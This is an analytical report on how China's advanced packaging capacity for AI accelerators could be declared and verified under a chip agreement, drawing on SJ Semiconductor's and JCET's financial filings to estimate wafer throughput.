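# Declaring China's advanced packaging capacity for AI chips

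## How an AI accelerator is packaged, and what a declaration would state

Semiconductor packaging is the last stage of chip manufacturing. A factory prints circuits on a round silicon wafer, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, and a packager mounts the dies on a substrate, a base that protects them and connects them to a circuit board. An ordinary chip has a single die. An AI accelerator, a processor built for training or running AI models, usually has one or more processor dies beside stacks of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An ordinary substrate cannot hold enough wires to carry the data between processor and memory, so makers of high-end accelerators use advanced packaging, which fits far more connections between dies.

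China has a particular reason to invest in advanced packaging. Export controls restrict its access to the machines that make the most advanced wafers, but chip designers can recover part of the lost performance by joining several dies that domestic factories can make. SJ Semiconductor's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of a packaging company in Jiangyin, near Shanghai, calls this the most practical way for China to build powerful chips with its own processes. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the service, but customers have been buying it.

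If states agreed to limit the number of accelerators they make, or at least to report it, each government would submit a declaration, a formal statement of its sites, capacity or output. The other parties would want a way to check the declared figures. The packaging line is an obvious place for a checkpoint, a stage of production where inspectors count items. Whether the line's records could confirm or refute a declared total depends first on what physically happens there.

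### From wafer to finished package

The best-documented process is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates the field. It is a form of 2.5D packaging, in which the dies lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes each step of the version with a silicon interposer, and SJ Semiconductor lists matching techniques for its own silicon line.

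The packager first processes the processor wafer by bumping, which uses sputtering, lithography, electroplating and etching to form metal bumps on the wafer's surface. These bumps will serve as each die's electrical contacts. SJ Semiconductor can make bumps 12 micrometres wide at a spacing of 20 micrometres, with several hundred thousand on one die. The next step is wafer test, in which automated equipment presses needles onto each die while the wafer is still whole and checks voltages, currents, timing and function. A saw then separates the dies, and only those that passed go forward, because a bad die discovered later would spoil an expensive assembly.

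The interposer starts as a separate blank wafer. Machines etch deep, narrow holes into it, line them with insulation and fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry power and signals up from below, but at this point they stop partway through the silicon. The factory then builds several layers of copper wiring on top and adds small copper pillars capped with solder. A silicon interposer of this kind contains metal wiring but no transistors. Making it resembles ordinary wafer fabrication, which is why, as Patel and colleagues point out, foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs) tend to do 2.5D packaging in-house. Packagers such as ASE and Amkor had to buy the interposer from a foundry.

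A bonding machine turns each processor and memory die face down and places it on its pads on the interposer wafer. An oven then melts the solder, which attaches all the dies at once. Resin fills the gaps under the dies and then encases them. The packager flips the wafer and grinds the back of the interposer until it is about 100 micrometres thick and the copper ends of the vias are exposed.

In the last steps before final test, the packager adds larger solder bumps to the exposed back, cuts the wafer into units, and attaches each unit to a package substrate, the rigid base that will sit on a circuit board. In the final test, the package runs under power and passes or fails as a whole. SJ Semiconductor is developing a test platform for packages that draw 1,200 watts.

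Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for a dataset on accelerator components, assumes one to four weeks for wafer test and cutting, then about eight more for packaging, assembly and final test. A busy line therefore always holds about two months' worth of unfinished accelerators.

### Silicon, organic layers and bridges

A lithography machine exposes at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, an area called the reticle limit. A large processor die nearly fills that area, so a silicon interposer that also holds memory has to be larger. Manufacturers make larger interposers by stitching several exposures together. TSMC's product page, *CoWoS®*, gives a maximum of 3.3 reticles, or roughly 2,700 square millimetres, for its silicon version, and SJ Semiconductor gives about three reticles for its own. Beyond that size, the thin interposer is liable to crack or peel during processing, and the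 chance of a defect rises with its area.

An organic interposer replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. It is cheaper and more flexible, but its wiring is coarser. TSMC quotes lines and gaps two micrometres wide, compared with sub-micrometre lines in silicon. It can also warp. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, believed that AMD had designed its MI300 accelerator for an organic interposer and switched to silicon because of warping.

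A silicon bridge is a compromise between the two materials. Small pieces of silicon sit only where two dies need dense connections, and coarser wiring carries the other connections. TSMC embeds its bridges in an organic interposer. Intel embeds them directly in the package substrate, so it needs no separate interposer (*Chiplet-Gym*, 2024).

3D stacking places active dies on top of one another and connects them vertically, either through very small bumps or by bonding copper directly to copper, a method called hybrid bonding. HBM is a 3D stack that goes into a 2.5D package as a single component. Stacking the memory on the processor would save space, but in 2023 Patel and colleagues thought heat and cost ruled it out.

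| Type | What connects the dies | TSMC's version | SJ Semiconductor's version, and its status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer | One stitched sheet of silicon | CoWoS-S, in volume since 2012 | SmartPoser-Si: large-scale production |
| Organic interposer | Polymer and copper layers | CoWoS-R, in volume since 2023 | SmartPoser-RDL: small trial runs |
| Silicon bridge | Small silicon pieces within an organic interposer | CoWoS-L, in volume since 2024 | SmartPoser-BD: full process verified |
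| 3D stacking | Vertical bumps or direct copper bonds | SoIC | SmartPoser-3DIC: large-scale production with bumps; hybrid bonding verified only |

These categories would matter in drafting a declaration because the industry does not agree on what counts as 2.5D. SJ Semiconductor defines it by the interposer. *PlaceIT* (2025), a study of how to lay out the links between dies, also counts packages whose dies sit side by side on a plain organic substrate. A treaty using the narrower definition would miss Intel's bridges, while the broader one would cover many products unrelated to AI. It would probably be safer to define the declared item by its contents, for example as any package that joins a processor die to high-bandwidth memory, and to record the packaging type as a detail. This definition would still leave out accelerators that use other memory.

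### The first countable object

An AI accelerator exists only after its parts are assembled, and those parts come from different places. AnandTech's *3DFabric* describes a typical graphics processor with HBM, in which one company makes the processor, another makes the memory, and the interposer can come from a third source.

Counting accelerators by their components would be awkward. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 has a central processor die of 814 square millimetres with six positions for memory around it. In the 80-gigabyte version, only five positions hold a working stack, and the sixth may hold a dummy, a blank piece of silicon that gives the package structural support. Each working stack contains eight memory dies and a controller die. With the dummy and the interposer included, one H100 contains 48 pieces of silicon. An inspector at the memory factory would count 45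 of them, or five if counting stacks, and an inspector at the processor factory would count one. The ratios would be different for the next product, and some accelerators have more than one processor die.

Parts also wait to be packaged. In 2023 Nvidia had TSMC start a large number of H100 wafers well before there was capacity to package them, and the nearly finished wafers sat in what the industry calls a die bank. A count of processor dies that summer would have been well above the number of accelerators in existence, and some of those dies would later fail in packaging.

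Assembly removes most of this ambiguity. Once the oven has fixed a processor and its memory to one interposer, both are lost if the package fails, and Epoch AI allows for such losses in its cost estimates. Sawing the interposer wafer apart produces the first separate units. Mounting each unit on a substrate completes the package, and a final test establishes that it works. The packages then go onto circuit boards and into servers and data centres, so a later count would have to cover many more places.

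A count of finished packages would include more than accelerators, because networking chips, supercomputer processors and programmable chips use the same packaging process. Inspectors would have to know which product each package was, and an agreement would have to specify whether a package with two processor dies counts once or twice.

### Who packages chips in China

Most of the companies concerned are contract packagers, which package and test chips for others. The industry calls this outsourced semiconductor assembly and test, or OSAT. SJ Semiconductor describes itself as one of the earliest and largest producers of silicon-interposer packages in mainland China. It began in 2014 as an alliance between the foundry SMIC and the packager JCET, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips*. JCET is the country's largest packager and sells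 multi-die packaging under the name XDFOI. Tongfu Microelectronics built up its experience through what the market research firm TrendForce calls a close partnership with AMD. Huatian Technology, from Tianshui in Gansu province, is another large listed packager.

Besides them, there is a longer list of specialist packaging houses and startups that build products from chiplets, small dies intended for combination. Li (2026) found in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* that these firms, too, were increasingly aiming at AI and high-performance computing. Some chip designers, foundries and memory makers also run captive lines for their own products. These lines need not sell anything to outside customers or report packaging as a business.

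A contract packager does not usually own the chips it packages. SJ Semiconductor receives wafers from its customers, buys its own materials, processes the wafers to order and charges a fee, so its accounts record fees for a service. Its production system should also have a record of wafers received and packages sent back, which is much closer to what an inspector would want. On a captive line, this transfer takes place between two departments of one company and may never appear on an invoice.

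### Capacity, plans, throughput and good output

Reports on the industry use "capacity" for several different things. Installed capacity is the most that the equipment now in place could process in a given period, usually measured in wafers per month. In 2.5D packaging, these are ordinarily interposer wafers with dies on them. Planned capacity is what a company intends to install. Throughput is what a line actually processed. Good output is the part of throughput that passed final test, and only this part consists of working accelerators.

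Chinese companies announced plans for substantial packaging capacity in 2026. Li (2026), in *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant*, reported that JCET planned to invest 7.8 billion yuan in Lingang, a district of Shanghai. SJ Semiconductor broke ground on a 9.8-billion-yuan project in Jiangyin on 12 May and on a 10-billion-yuan plant for 3D stacking in Lingang on 29 June. These sums show intent and perhaps scale, but no one can use them to estimate how many accelerators the plants could package until the equipment is in place and it is known what it will package.

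A packaging plant can have room for far more production than its installed equipment can handle, as TSMC's plant at Zhunan shows. When it opened in June 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that its cleanrooms had space for up to a million wafers a year across several packaging technologies, or about 83,000 a month. The benchmarks that Epoch AI uses put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of that year between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month. The two figures do not cover quite the same technologies, but most of the difference was unused cleanroom space.

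To compare the four meanings, suppose a packaging line has equipment for 1,000 interposer wafers a month, and its owner is building an extension for another 1,000. Each wafer is enough for 20 packages. In March the line processes 600 wafers, and 85 percent of the packages pass final test.

| Measure | Wafers per month | Packages per month |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity, with the extension | 2,000 | 40,000 |
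| Installed capacity | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Throughput in March | 600 | 12,000 |
| Good output in March | – | 10,200 |

An official could cite any of these figures in good faith as what the plant "can make" or "makes", and the largest is nearly four times the smallest. If each package held one processor die and four memory stacks, the 1,800 failures could use up 1,800 processors and 7,200 stacks without producing any accelerators. Anyone comparing deliveries of parts with finished goods would have to allow for these losses.

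Even the installed figure varies with the product and with which step is slowest. If the line switched to an interposer twice as large, 600 wafers would yield roughly 6,000 packages instead of 12,000, with no change to the equipment. The figure can also grow without a new building, since other kinds of packaging use some of the same machines. Patel and colleagues noted in 2023 that idle lines for smartphone chips could take over parts of the CoWoS process, including plating, grinding, moulding and die placement.

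A declaration would also need to date its capacity figure, because capacity is a rate at a particular moment and goes out of date quickly in a growing industry. The midpoints of Epoch AI's benchmark ranges put TSMC's capacity at about 14,500 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 37,500 a year later. Multiplying the end-of-2024 figure by twelve gives 450,000 wafers for 2024, but if growth was steady, the line could have processed only about 312,000. A state that truthfully declared its year-end capacity could thus lead other parties to overestimate annual production by more than 40 percent.

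### What a declaration might contain

No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to require China, or any other state, to declare its advanced packaging capacity. The contents of such a declaration are therefore a matter of design, and the production process suggests most of them:

- Sites: the address of every building where a company bumps wafers, makes interposers, attaches dies or runs final tests. Captive lines would have to be on the list, and so would plants under construction.
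- Lines: for each one, the type of packaging, the steps it performs, and where the remaining steps take place. Without this, a wafer that one plant bumps and another assembles could appear in two totals.
- Capacity: installed capacity in interposer wafers per month on a stated date, with the slowest step and the product assumed. Planned capacity would go in a separate column with an expected starting date.
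- Monthly throughput: wafers started, wafers completed and packages sent to final test, for each product, together with the number of packages per wafer. Starts and completions need separate entries, because with a passage of about two months the packages that leave in March mostly entered in January.
- Packaging yield: packages that passed final test as a share of those started, and what became of the rejects.
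- Customers: the company that ordered each product, the suppliers of its processor dies and memory, and the recipient of the finished packages.

Companies would most resist declaring the last two items, yield and customer lists. Yield reveals how competitive a packager is, and customer lists reveal who is preparing which product. Listed companies already withhold such details. SJ Semiconductor's prospectus for its share offering identifies its largest client only as "customer A", as TrendForce noted. Companies outside China are reluctant too. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI has to work from analysts' estimates. A declaration could go to a small inspectorate bound by confidentiality rules instead of being published, though a government would still have to trust the inspectorate with the information.

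A declaration would need to define its terms as carefully as it lists the items to be declared. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention found this when they had to define "production capacity". Wafers per month is a poor unit if one state counts bumped processor wafers and another counts assembled interposers. "Yield" could cover die attachment alone or everything up to final test.

Once the terms are fixed, the entries constrain one another. Throughput cannot exceed installed capacity. Packages started must equal wafers started times packages per wafer, and good output must equal packages completed times yield. If the owner of the invented line declared 30,000 working accelerators for March, the capacity entry alone would show that this was false, because the equipment could not have started more than 20,000. A false declaration of 6,000 would be much harder to catch, because it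 is within the line's capacity and would agree with every other entry if the owner had lowered the declared throughput to match. A limit on accelerators gives owners a reason to declare too few, and the capacity figure is nearly useless for detecting this. An inspector would need the wafer-by-wafer production records or an independent count of the dies and memory going in.

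## What SJ Semiconductor's filings reveal

Outsiders cannot see a packager's wafer-by-wafer records, but a company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts. SJ Semiconductor's accounts are the natural place to start in China because packages that join several dies bring in more than half of its revenue. At a larger, more general packager, revenue from the same business could easily go unnoticed in the total.

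### From joint venture to listed company

SMIC and JCET founded the company in August 2014. Its first customer was Qualcomm, the American phone-chip designer, according to *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (陈 and 李, 2025), in which two analysts at the brokerage Huaan Securities summarise an early version of the company's prospectus. Qualcomm's investment arm and China's national chip fund invested alongside SMIC in November 2015. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it goods covered by US export rules. SMIC sold its 55.87 percent stake for US$397 million in 2021, and the company then took its present name.

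Because SMIC sold its majority stake, SJ Semiconductor reports its packaging revenue separately, not as part of a much larger foundry's accounts. Its shares began trading on 21 April 2026 on the Shanghai exchange's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, according to its listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026). The offering raised 4.78 billion yuan after costs. No shareholder controls the company, and the largest, an investment fund from the city of Wuxi, held 10.89 percent before trading began.

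According to SJ Semiconductor's notice to investors, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股意向书提示性公告* (2026), the company posted its full prospectus and the annexes on the exchange's website. Its directors accept legal liability for false statements in the listing announcement and the 2026 half-year report, though the latter is unaudited. The company wrote for investors, who reward growth, so it had little reason to understate its sales, whereas a government hiding accelerators would want the figures to look small. Accounts that predate any agreement are therefore a useful baseline for a later declaration, even though they record money and not wafers.

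### Rapid growth, then almost none

SJ Semiconductor divides its revenue among three businesses: bumping and wafer testing; wafer-level packaging, mostly of single chips for phones and other consumer devices; and multi-chip packaging, which includes the 2.5D lines and is the one that matters for accelerators. In the table, the figures up to mid-2025 come from 陈 and 李. The last row is the figure for the first half of 2025 increased by the growth the company reported for the first half of 2026.

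| Period | Multi-chip packaging revenue, million yuan | Average per month | Share of main revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 86 | 7 | 5% |
| 2023 | 745 | 62 | 25% |
| 2024 | 2,079 | 173 | 44% |
| First half of 2025 | 1,782 | 297 | 56% |
| First half of 2026 | about 1,828 | 305 | 54% |

In 2022, SJ Semiconductor was still building and testing its multi-chip lines. Two and a half years later, monthly revenue from those lines was about forty times as high. Growth then nearly stopped, and multi-chip revenue in the first half of 2026 was only 2.61 percent higher than a year before. Over the same period, revenue rose 13.55 percent in bumping and testing and 10.60 percent in wafer-level packaging.

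Flat revenue could mean that the production line had hit its limit. The half-year report is consistent with that, since it describes the supply of core materials for multi-chip packaging as tight, without naming the materials. (The later discussion of analysts' production models covers whether memory or packaging limits Chinese accelerator output.) But revenue can also stay flat while the number of wafers rises, and SJ Semiconductor's recent history suggests two ways this could have happened.

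One is price. 陈 and 李 report that in 2024 the company agreed lower prices with its main customers in return for more business, which helped push the gross margin on multi-chip packaging down from 26.7 to 19.8 percent. If the average price fell again, by 10 percent between the two half-years, the number of wafers would have risen by 14 percent.

The other concerns who pays for the interposer. For some 2.5D products, the customer supplies expensive materials, including silicon interposers, and the packager only processes them. The share of sales under this arrangement rose in the first half of 2025, and the company's costs per unit fell. Its revenue per wafer presumably fell too, since a packager cannot charge for a part it did not buy. Suppose the packager charges 30,000 yuan to process a wafer and another 20,000 if it has to buy the interposer wafer. A line that processes 1,000 wafers, with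 customers supplying the interposers for 200 of them, takes in 46 million yuan. If customers supply 600, the line takes in 38 million, or 17 percent less, for the same work.

But this arrangement also helps an inspector, because interposers that come from outside leave records at both the company that made them and the company that paid for them. An owner who wanted to hide packages would have to make those records agree with the packager's.

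Some of the multi-chip revenue is unrelated to accelerators. About 5 percent in 2024 and early 2025 came from engineering work, such as developing a process or making trial samples. From 2025 the category also included large-scale production of a stacked package meant for high-end phone processors, which sells for less than a 2.5D package. 陈 and 李 describe the remainder as mainly 2.5D but do not give its exact share.

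### One customer buys most of it

SJ Semiconductor depends on a few customers. According to its listing announcement, the largest accounted for 40.56 percent of revenue in 2022, 68.91 percent in 2023, 73.45 percent in 2024 and 74.40 percent in the first half of 2025. The five largest together accounted for 90.87 percent in the first half of 2025. If the same company was the largest customer throughout, it accounted for about nine-tenths of revenue growth between 2022 and 2024.

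The figures cover all three businesses together, but they still set a minimum for the largest customer's share of multi-chip packaging revenue. In the first half of 2025, the company's revenue was 3,178 million yuan, of which the largest customer paid about 2,364 million and all other customers about 814 million. Multi-chip packaging brought in 1,782 million. Even if the other customers spent their entire 814 million on it, the largest customer must have paid the remaining 968 million, or 54 percent. Its actual share could be anywhere from 54 to 100 percent.

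Knowing this buyer's name would therefore help an inspector a great deal, because comparing the packager's deliveries with the buyer's receipts could cover more than half of the line. The prospectus calls the buyer "customer A", as TrendForce noted. The listing announcement warns investors about customer concentration but describes the five largest customers only as well-known companies in the industry, without explaining why it omits their names. The 2026 half-year report keeps the general warning about concentration but drops the percentages and the references to the largest customer.

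The company that places a packaging order may be a chip designer, but it could also be a foundry or a trading subsidiary that passes the packages on. If an agreement required packaging companies to declare only their direct customers, a truthful declaration might not identify whose accelerators were being packaged.

Practically all of SJ Semiconductor's sales go through one subsidiary in Jiangyin, whose reported revenue for 2024 and for the first half of 2025 matches the whole group's to the last published digit. The company once had production lines in Shanghai, but it was moving that equipment in 2022. A declaration of its sites should therefore be short until the new plant in Lingang opens. The accounts cannot show how many buildings the subsidiary uses, or whether it sends some production steps to another firm.

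### Capacity, equipment and plans

The public account gives more trends than figures for the quantities that a declaration would need most. 陈 and 李 report that utilisation, the share of capacity in use, was low in 2022, when the Shanghai plant closed for more than three months during the pandemic. It rose later, and the multi-chip lines were busier in the first half of 2025 than in 2024. Average prices for multi-chip packaging fell in the same half-year, partly because of the cheaper phone packages. The account gives no figures for utilisation or these prices, and it gives installed capacity only as a ranking. At the end of 2024, the company had the largest capacity in mainland China for bumping 12-inch wafers, the standard size for advanced chips. The management discussion in the 2026 half-year report adds no wafer counts, utilisation rates or prices.

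According to SJ Semiconductor, it spent 1.84 billion yuan in cash on equipment, buildings and other long-term assets in 2022, 3.97 billion in 2023, 4.37 billion in 2024 and 2.12 billion in the first half of 2025. The total of 12.3 billion yuan is nearly as much as the company's revenue over the same period. The spending covered all three of its businesses, so it doesn't measure 2.5D capacity, but it confirms that the company bought equipment to support its growth in sales.

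SJ Semiconductor kept expanding after growth in its multi-chip revenue stalled. In the first half of 2026, unfinished construction on its balance sheet fell by 36 percent because the company finished installing machines and put them to use. Debts to suppliers rose by 39 percent, mainly because it bought more production equipment. The workforce grew from an estimated 6,000 to 6,700, based on the published share of research staff. The company also attributes part of its higher costs to depreciation and labour for new capacity. Perhaps most of the new machines were for bumping, or the multi-chip lines had spare capacity, or they processed more wafers at a lower price each. The accounts are consistent with all three explanations, which would lead to quite different estimates of how many accelerators the plant could finish.

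The filings give wafer figures only for future capacity. The prospectus describes two projects, both on the existing Jiangyin site, that the share offering would help to fund. The company has since started two more.

| Project | Site | Stated addition, wafers per month | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-chip packaging | Existing Jiangyin site | 16,000 multi-chip and 80,000 bumping | Proceeding to plan |
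| High-density 3D stacking | Existing Jiangyin site | 4,000 | Proceeding to plan |
| Fine-line system packaging, phase one | New land in Jiangyin | None in the half-year report | Construction began 12 May |
| 3D integrated chips, phase one | Lingang, Shanghai | None in the half-year report | Construction began 29 June |

The 16,000 wafers cover several kinds of multi-chip packaging, including the stacked packages for phone processors, so only some of them will be for 2.5D. They add to an existing capacity that the summary does not state, and part of the addition may already exist. Jiangsu province listed the project among its major projects in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the company may well have begun installing equipment before it sold any shares. Adding the full 16,000 to an estimate of current capacity could therefore count some machines twice.

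Adding the 80,000 wafers of bumping would be a worse mistake, because it would count the same accelerators twice. The five-to-one ratio also suggests that much of the bumping capacity is for other products.

The budgets of the two newer projects are a weak basis for estimating their capacity. The 16,000-wafer project has a budget of 8.4 billion yuan, and at the same cost per wafer the new 9.8-billion-yuan plant in Jiangyin would add about 18,700 a month. But SJ Semiconductor intends the new plant to strengthen all three of its businesses and does not say in what proportions, so this estimate is little better than a guess. For Lingang, the company describes its budget as approximate and says it will spend the money as construction requires. The company does seem to have begun acting on its plans. Its intangible assets rose more than fivefold in six months, to 447 million yuan, mainly because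 it acquired land-use rights.

The company also warns investors that it may not find enough work for the new capacity. Its packages may also get larger. In the first half of 2026, it finished developing a process for silicon-bridge packages of six reticles, twice the size of its largest silicon interposer. If customers switched to these larger packages, doubling wafer capacity would leave the number of packages roughly unchanged.

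### Testing the 85 percent figure

The most quoted claim about the company is that it has about 85 percent of the 2.5D market in mainland China. The figure, which comes from China Insights Consultancy and appears in the prospectus, is a share of the market's 2024 revenue. It is not a share of packages, so it does not show that an inspectorate could watch this one company and miss little. 陈 and 李 repeat the figure without giving the method behind it.

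In 2024 the company earned 1,963 million yuan from multi-chip packaging services, excluding engineering work. If all of this was 2.5D, the claim implies that the whole mainland market was worth about 2,309 million yuan, which leaves 346 million for all other sellers combined. That is a small sum for an industry with several large packagers, but possible at such an early stage. A single rival with 2.5D sales of more than about 350 million yuan in 2024 would contradict the claim.

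Captive lines are a bigger difficulty because they may have no packaging revenue to count. The consultancy could have assigned their work a notional value, but nothing in the published claim suggests that it did. Suppose it left captive lines out, and they did as much 2.5D packaging in 2024 as SJ Semiconductor. For every 100 units of work the consultancy counted, 85 of them SJ Semiconductor's, it would have missed another 85. The company's share of all the work would then be 85 out of 185, or 46 percent. If captive lines did half as much, its share would be 60 percent. In both cases, 85 percent would still be correct as its share of sales.

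Revenue also distorts the comparison among companies that do sell packaging. A packager that buys interposers and charges for them has higher sales per wafer than one whose customers supply their own. SJ Semiconductor does both, so its share of wafers could be higher or lower than its share of revenue, depending on its rivals' mix.

The figure also depends on how the market is defined. The company's interposer-based definition would exclude an AI processor whose dies sit directly on an ordinary substrate, a method that Chinese industry standards treat as conventional packaging. A market defined by packaging sales in the mainland also excludes chips packaged abroad for Chinese designers.

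Finally, the 85 percent figure is nearly two years old. SJ Semiconductor names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian among the competitors moving into multi-chip packaging, and warns that it could lose its lead. In late 2026, the safest reading of the figure is that two years earlier SJ Semiconductor made most of the 2.5D packages that anyone in mainland China sold. That is a good reason to inspect the company first, but dividing its output by 0.85 would be a poor way to calculate the national total.

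### From revenue to wafers

An outsider can estimate the number of wafers by dividing revenue by an average price per wafer. In the first half of 2025, multi-chip revenue was 1,782 million yuan, or 1,686 million excluding engineering work, which averages 281 million a month. At 40,000 yuan per wafer, that would be about 7,000 wafers a month.

The problem is that the 40,000 yuan price is an assumption, and the company's plans provide only a loose lower limit and no upper limit. Its 8.4-billion-yuan project would add 192,000 multi-chip wafers a year, or about 44,000 yuan of investment for each wafer of annual capacity. If the equipment ran at full capacity for ten years, the investment would come to about 4,400 yuan per wafer. Over five years, it would be about 8,800. The bumping lines in the same project would earn back some of this. The price must also cover materials, labour and profit,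 so an average below 10,000 yuan looks unlikely.

The following table uses three assumed prices, chosen for illustration. The 2026 figures are also based on the assumption that engineering work made up the same share of revenue as a year earlier.

| Period | At 20,000 yuan per wafer | At 40,000 yuan | At 80,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,900 wafers a month | 1,400 | 700 |
| 2024 | 8,200 | 4,100 | 2,000 |
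| First half of 2025 | 14,000 | 7,000 | 3,500 |
| First half of 2026 | 14,400 | 7,200 | 3,600 |

For each period, the highest estimate is four times the lowest, and other uncertainties widen the range. For example, if 20% of the revenue in early 2025 came from phone packages, the lowest estimate for 2.5D would drop to about 2,800 wafers a month, one-fifth of the highest. Estimating the number of accelerators from these wafer figures would add uncertainty about package size and yield, which are covered in a later section.

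Comparing periods down a column is also risky because the price changed. Monthly revenue from multi-chip packaging services was 72 percent higher in the first half of 2025 than in 2024. Since the average price fell, the volume of work must have grown by more than that, though some of the increase was in phone packages. It is uncertain whether volume rose or fell from 2025 to 2026, because a modest price cut would mean that the plant processed noticeably more wafers, while a small price rise would mean that it processed fewer.

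Even so, inspectors could use the accounts to detect a crude false declaration. Suppose China had declared that the company processed 1,000 multi-chip wafers a month in early 2025. The revenue would then imply a price of 281,000 yuan per wafer, and inspectors could reasonably ask why customers paid so much. A declaration of 50,000 wafers would imply 5,600 yuan each, probably too little to pay for the plant. But declarations of 4,000 and 12,000 would imply prices of about 70,000 and 23,000 yuan, and the accounts alone give no grounds for rejecting either. China could therefore declare 4,000 wafers when the plant processed 12,000, hiding two-thirds of its output.

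One real contract price for a major product would narrow the range considerably, and so would a physical measure of activity. SJ Semiconductor says its Jiangyin subsidiary reports to Jiangsu province's public environmental disclosure system. The plant runs mainly on electricity and natural gas and discharges wastewater. Monthly figures for all three would depend on how many wafers the plant processed, not on what customers paid, but an analyst would still have to separate the 2.5D lines from the much larger volume of bumping.

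## What JCET, Tongfu and other contract packagers disclose

SJ Semiconductor's larger rivals also publish accounts, but multi-chip packaging is only a small part of their business. JCET, which helped found SJ Semiconductor, had revenue of about 18.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, nearly six times SJ Semiconductor's. JCET holds more than 35 percent of the Chinese packaging market, according to Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion*. Most of its work is for phones, consumer devices and other ordinary products.

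### JCET's 2.5D business

The glossary in JCET's *2025 年半年度报告* (2025) defines XDFOI, the company's multi-die packaging, as a very-high-density form of fan-out packaging. In fan-out packaging, the packager places separate dies on a temporary carrier, encases them in resin, and builds copper wiring that extends beyond their edges. When the wiring is fine enough to connect neighbouring dies, it serves as an organic interposer. JCET uses the name XDFOI for a family of 2.5D and 3D processes, whose products include car electronics as well as AI processors.

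In JCET's figures, this business is most visible at JCET Microelectronics, a subsidiary in Jiangyin that serves customers in high-performance computing. JCET (2025) reported that the subsidiary had steadily raised production since starting up in 2024. By the first quarter of 2026, JCET described its volume production as stable. The subsidiary earned a little over 40 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and 204 million in the full year, so it earned about 160 million in the second half, or 27 million a month. At 40,000 yuan per wafer, the middle price assumed earlier for SJ Semiconductor, that would be nearly 700 wafers a month. It would be about 1,400 at the lower price and 340 at the higher one.

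These estimates are less reliable than the ones for SJ Semiconductor, because the subsidiary may also do work other than 2.5D, and other JCET plants may do some 2.5D work. But they are consistent with the claim that SJ Semiconductor had 85 percent of the mainland's 2.5D market in 2024, which would leave about 346 million yuan for all other sellers.

The rest of JCET's revenue is much harder to interpret. The company divides it by the type of product its customers make:

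| Market, 2025 | Revenue, million yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | 14,149 | 36.4% |
| Consumer electronics | 9,173 | 23.6% |
| Computing | 8,279 | 21.3% |
| Cars | 3,732 | 9.6% |
| Industrial and medical | 3,537 | 9.1% |

Accelerators belong under computing, which grew by 42 percent in 2025. Crediting that growth to AI chips would be a mistake. JCET Microelectronics' entire revenue equals only 2.5 percent of the category. In 2024 JCET completed its purchase of a flash memory packaging plant formerly owned by the American storage company SanDisk. The plant had revenue of 3,621 million yuan in 2025. If JCET counts storage as computing, the plant could account for more than two-fifths of the category and much of its growth.

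Packaging a large number of accelerators could account for only a small share of JCET's revenue. One percent of its 2025 revenue is 389 million yuan, which would cover 2.5D packaging for about 9,700 wafers at 40,000 yuan per wafer. With 20 packages on each wafer, as in the hypothetical production line described earlier, those wafers would carry about 194,000 accelerators before losses. Ordinary changes in phone orders could easily hide a one percent change in revenue.

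JCET's total also includes packaging done outside China. Its South Korean subsidiary had sales of 6,558 million yuan in the first half of 2025, equal to about 35 percent of the group's revenue, although some of those sales may have been to other JCET companies. An inspector starting from the group's accounts would first have to subtract everything packaged abroad.

Profit is a worse guide to packaging capacity than revenue. JCET reported that its net profit rose 79.4 percent in the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 5.0 percent. DIGITIMES's *Chinese OSAT earnings surge on AI packaging demand* (2026) found that net profit grew by up to 317 percent among five listed Chinese packagers, but that the recovery was far more uneven when one-off items were excluded.

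### Where JCET is spending its money

JCET plans to invest about 10 billion yuan in fixed assets in 2026, up from a planned 8.5 billion in 2025. Li (2026) reported in *JCET sets US$1.4bn capex for AI packaging expansion* that the budget covers packaging for AI, car electronics and some mainstream packaging. JCET could therefore spend at most that amount on accelerator packaging this year, and will probably spend far less.

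In June 2026 JCET announced a separate plan for a 7.8-billion-yuan plant in Lingang. It will set up a subsidiary with registered capital of 4 billion yuan to build the plant, Shen (2026) reported in *China's JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*. Adding these two sums to the annual budget could count the same money more than once, because the subsidiary's capital will presumably help pay for the plant, and any work on the plant during 2026 may come out of the annual budget.

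JCET expects to finish the first phase in Lingang, including equipment installation, in the second half of 2028. A second phase will add capacity, with timing that depends on demand and technology. According to Yicai, JCET did not disclose the product mix or planned annual capacity. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) lists production lines for the plant that cover fine wiring, fine-pitch bumping and multi-die packages, mainly for AI servers and high-end graphics processors. These processes make the plant relevant to an accelerator agreement, but they don't indicate how many wafers it will handle.

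The company also opened a plant at its Chengdong site in Jiangyin in June 2026. *JCET opens 3D packaging plant to target AI power modules, CPO demand* (Li, 2026) linked the plant to AI computing and data centres. The two products in the headline are ones that AI data centres buy in addition to accelerators. Power modules supply current to processors, and co-packaged optics (CPO) puts optical connections inside the package so that chips can exchange data as light.

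### Tongfu and its work for AMD

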